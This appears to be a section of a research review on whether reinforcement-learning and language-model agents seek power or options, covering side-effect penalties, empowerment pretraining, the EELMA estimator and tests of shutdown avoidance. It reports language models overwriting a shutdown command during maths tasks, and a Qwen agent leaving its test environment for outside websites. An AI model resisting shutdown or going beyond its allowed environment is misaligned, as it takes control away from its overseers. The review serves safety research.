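|---|---|---|
| Sampled rewards on which AUP scored higher | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the true reward | 472 | 495 |
| Difference on its inverse | −2 | −20 |

With this discount factor, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 250 in total. The mean difference in Options is therefore about 0.06 per step, a modest but fairly consistent advantage. In Damage, the AUP agent won about half the time, and a few large gains account for its positive mean. Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why the results differ between the two environments.

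AUP was built to avoid these side effects, so its large advantage on the true reward is unsurprising. The inverse reward is a harder test because it gives the agent 2 for causing the side effect, so the ordinary agent already has a head start at step 10. The AUP agent can still cause the side effect once it learns its reward, so it loses only the reward it missed while waiting. In Damage, it loses 20, which is about ten steps of reward at 2 per step. By contrast, an agent that has pushed the crate into the corner can't undo the damage when it learns the true reward.

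These results show that the AUP agent preserved more of its ability than an agent that ignored side effects. They don't show a drive to gain ability, since AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. To test for such a drive, we would need an environment where the agent can reach a state with more POWER than it would have by doing nothing. We would also need to compare these agents with one trained to maximize the delayed-specification score.

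In a further experiment, Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from the penalty, so that the agent was penalized for gains in average optimal value and rewarded for losses. Before step 10, it behaved the same as the AUP agent, which is penalized for losses too. These gridworlds are therefore probably too simple to show which kind of change an agent responds to. Both main agents also had a goal from the first step, so neither is an example of reward-free pretraining.

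### Pretraining with discounted empowerment

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, did train agents without a task, by rewarding them for having options. They worked in a gridworld with five actions and episodes of 32 steps. Empowerment over a single step says little about the longer term there, while over 32 steps it is nearly the same everywhere because the agent can reach almost every state. They therefore combined many horizons into one measure:

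discounted empowerment of s = Σ λᵏ · (empowerment of s over k + 1 steps)

The sum runs from k = 0 to 32, and λ = 0.95 gives longer horizons less weight. The agent first trains with this quantity as its reward in each state. The designer then replaces that reward with one for reaching a goal and continues training the same policy.

The simpler algorithms were trained separately on every possible goal, which took 835 runs per algorithm. The two more advanced algorithms, PPO and DQN, received images showing the goal, which changed at random between episodes. The table compares pretrained agents with agents trained from scratch, both with deterministic movement.

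| Algorithm | Effect of pretraining |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, which learns directly from total returns | Learned faster |
| REINFORCE with a baseline to reduce noise | Learned faster, by at least as much |
| Actor-critic, which also learns to estimate values | Learned faster |
| PPO, a more advanced actor-critic method | No clear improvement |
| DQN, which chooses actions by their estimated values | Learned faster and performed better at the end, but by a small margin |

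In a second version of the gridworld, the agent veered left or right 20% of the time. REINFORCE agents pretrained on five-step empowerment again learned faster than agents trained from scratch. Schneider and colleagues suspect that pretraining reduces noise in learning, which would explain why it helps less with algorithms that already reduce that noise. The pretrained REINFORCE agents had taken 16 million steps without a task reward before fine-tuning began, so their advantage was that they needed less training afterwards.

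They also compared two policies based on empowerment. One acts in whatever way carries the most information about the next state, wherever the agent is. The other moves towards states with more empowerment. Both helped REINFORCE agents learn faster than agents trained from scratch, and the second helped more.

Even so, this is evidence of better skill, since only the reward function changes between pretraining and the task. The experiments also don't compare empowerment with coverage or curiosity pretraining, so we can't tell how much of the benefit is specific to empowerment.

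Schneider and colleagues measured reward, and their gridworld had no shutdown state and no resources to collect. We could easily add a square that the agent can never leave. An agent pretrained on discounted empowerment should avoid that square before it has a task. We could then make the square the goal and measure how long the agent takes to learn to go there. If it learns this goal more slowly than an agent trained from scratch, but learns other goals faster, its preference for having options has probably persisted into the task.

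### Estimating empowerment in language-model agents

A program can calculate empowerment exactly in a gridworld, but an agent that uses websites or software has far too many possible states for this. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents EELMA, a method that estimates empowerment from records of what such agents read and do.

EELMA estimates the agent's own effective empowerment, the kind of mutual information that the Overcooked assistant maximized for a person. This is difficult to measure in text because different wordings can describe the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". EELMA therefore converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

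It then trains neural networks to distinguish the text that really followed from texts taken from other runs. They produce one score using the current text and the agent's action, and another using the current text alone. The estimate is

average of [score with the action − score without it]

If the action doesn't affect what happens later, knowing it doesn't help, so the difference should be close to zero. The calculation uses no rewards or goals, although the agents have goals while the researchers record their behaviour.

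Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on a text version of a gridworld and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. In both, they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. Across states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct calculations was between 0.80 and 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions, EELMA's typical errors were 0.05 bits in the gridworld and 0.13 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 bits for estimates that counted each wording as a separate state.

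The figure for the reworded puzzle is doubtful. Song and colleagues report elsewhere that the average estimate for this puzzle is 0.025 bits, while the true average is 0.295. If both averages cover the same states with the same weights, the typical error must be at least their difference of 0.27 bits. The evidence that EELMA works with varied language is therefore stronger for the gridworld than for the puzzle.

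They then compared estimated empowerment with average task reward. On WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 in three of the four domains. In the fourth, a shopping site, the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Across all four domains together, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was had even lower correlations with reward.

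On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model had estimated empowerment of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits on airline tasks, and the models with higher estimates also earned higher rewards. On retail tasks, where all three nearly always failed, the order of the estimates was reversed. The smaller models made many kinds of invalid request and received many kinds of error message, which the estimator counted as influence. On WebArena, one Qwen model left the test environment for outside websites in about 40% of its Reddit runs, which raised its estimated empowerment but didn't help it do its tasks.

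The experiment most relevant to power-seeking removed automatic log-in from a shop's administration site. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. When GPT-4o could remember its previous step, it logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Typing valid log-in details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information is never negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The estimator can therefore detect when an agent gains access to much more of its environment. But the tasks required logging in, so this is no evidence that the agent sought more access than it needed.

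EELMA could also miss a strong tendency to seek power. An agent that always enters C has an effective empowerment of 0 bits in the start state because its action is certain, while an agent that chooses at random has 1.585 bits, measured using the next state. To detect the first agent, we would have to measure what it could do after reaching C, using an estimate that doesn't depend on how it usually acts.

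### Survival and resources without a task

Earlier experiments did find agents that avoided dying without any task reward. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports this for agents trained to play video games using only curiosity. The researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because a reward for staying alive can alone produce high scores in some games. The agents still avoided dying. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, where they could already predict what would happen.

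Curiosity is different from keeping options open. In the small environment, the start state has the most POWER, so sending an agent back there would increase its options. A curious agent might avoid a move that a power-seeking agent would choose.

The maximum occupancy principle is closer to power-seeking. Agents that follow it maximize the entropy, or unpredictability, of their future sequences of actions and states. According to *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), they avoid dead ends, where they can only stay put, and often visit places that let them do more later, such as a place to refill an energy store. They also avoid a room that offers many actions if it contains many dead ends. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) repeats the claim about survival, citing earlier work.

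Even these agents needn't avoid shutdown completely. The small environment offers six paths, and without discounting, entropy is highest when an agent takes each of them equally often. Such an agent would enter A in one run out of six, as often as an agent trained on a single task from D. A random agent enters A twice as often, so someone who compared the pretrained agent only with a random one could mistake its lower rate for a special aversion to shutdown.

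Other experiments have used empowerment to balance unstable systems. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, trained an agent rewarded only for empowerment, and it learned to hold a pendulum upright, where gravity helps it reach other positions. Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, report that an agent trained with a related reward learns to balance, and to run and hop when they add a reward for moving forward. Both papers show that an agent can learn to seek out particular positions without a task, but we can infer little from balancing about how an agent would respond to being switched off.

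*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that pursuing empowerment often leads to power-seeking, but describes its results as mainly conceptual. The results assume unlimited computing power, among other things. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reviews direct tests of shutdown in language models. In one, models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down. Those models already had a task, so they may have been trying to finish it.

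A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that directly measures shutdown avoidance or resource gathering in agents pretrained without a reward. The maximum-occupancy agents come closest, but their objective rewards them for having a varied future, so they have a reason to survive even if no task ever arrives. Their behavior therefore can't show whether an agent trained only to do well on later tasks would learn to avoid shutdown while it waits. To test this, researchers would need an environment that has a permanent shutdown state and does not reset before the task, and they would need to train the waiting policy on the reward the agent later earns on the task.
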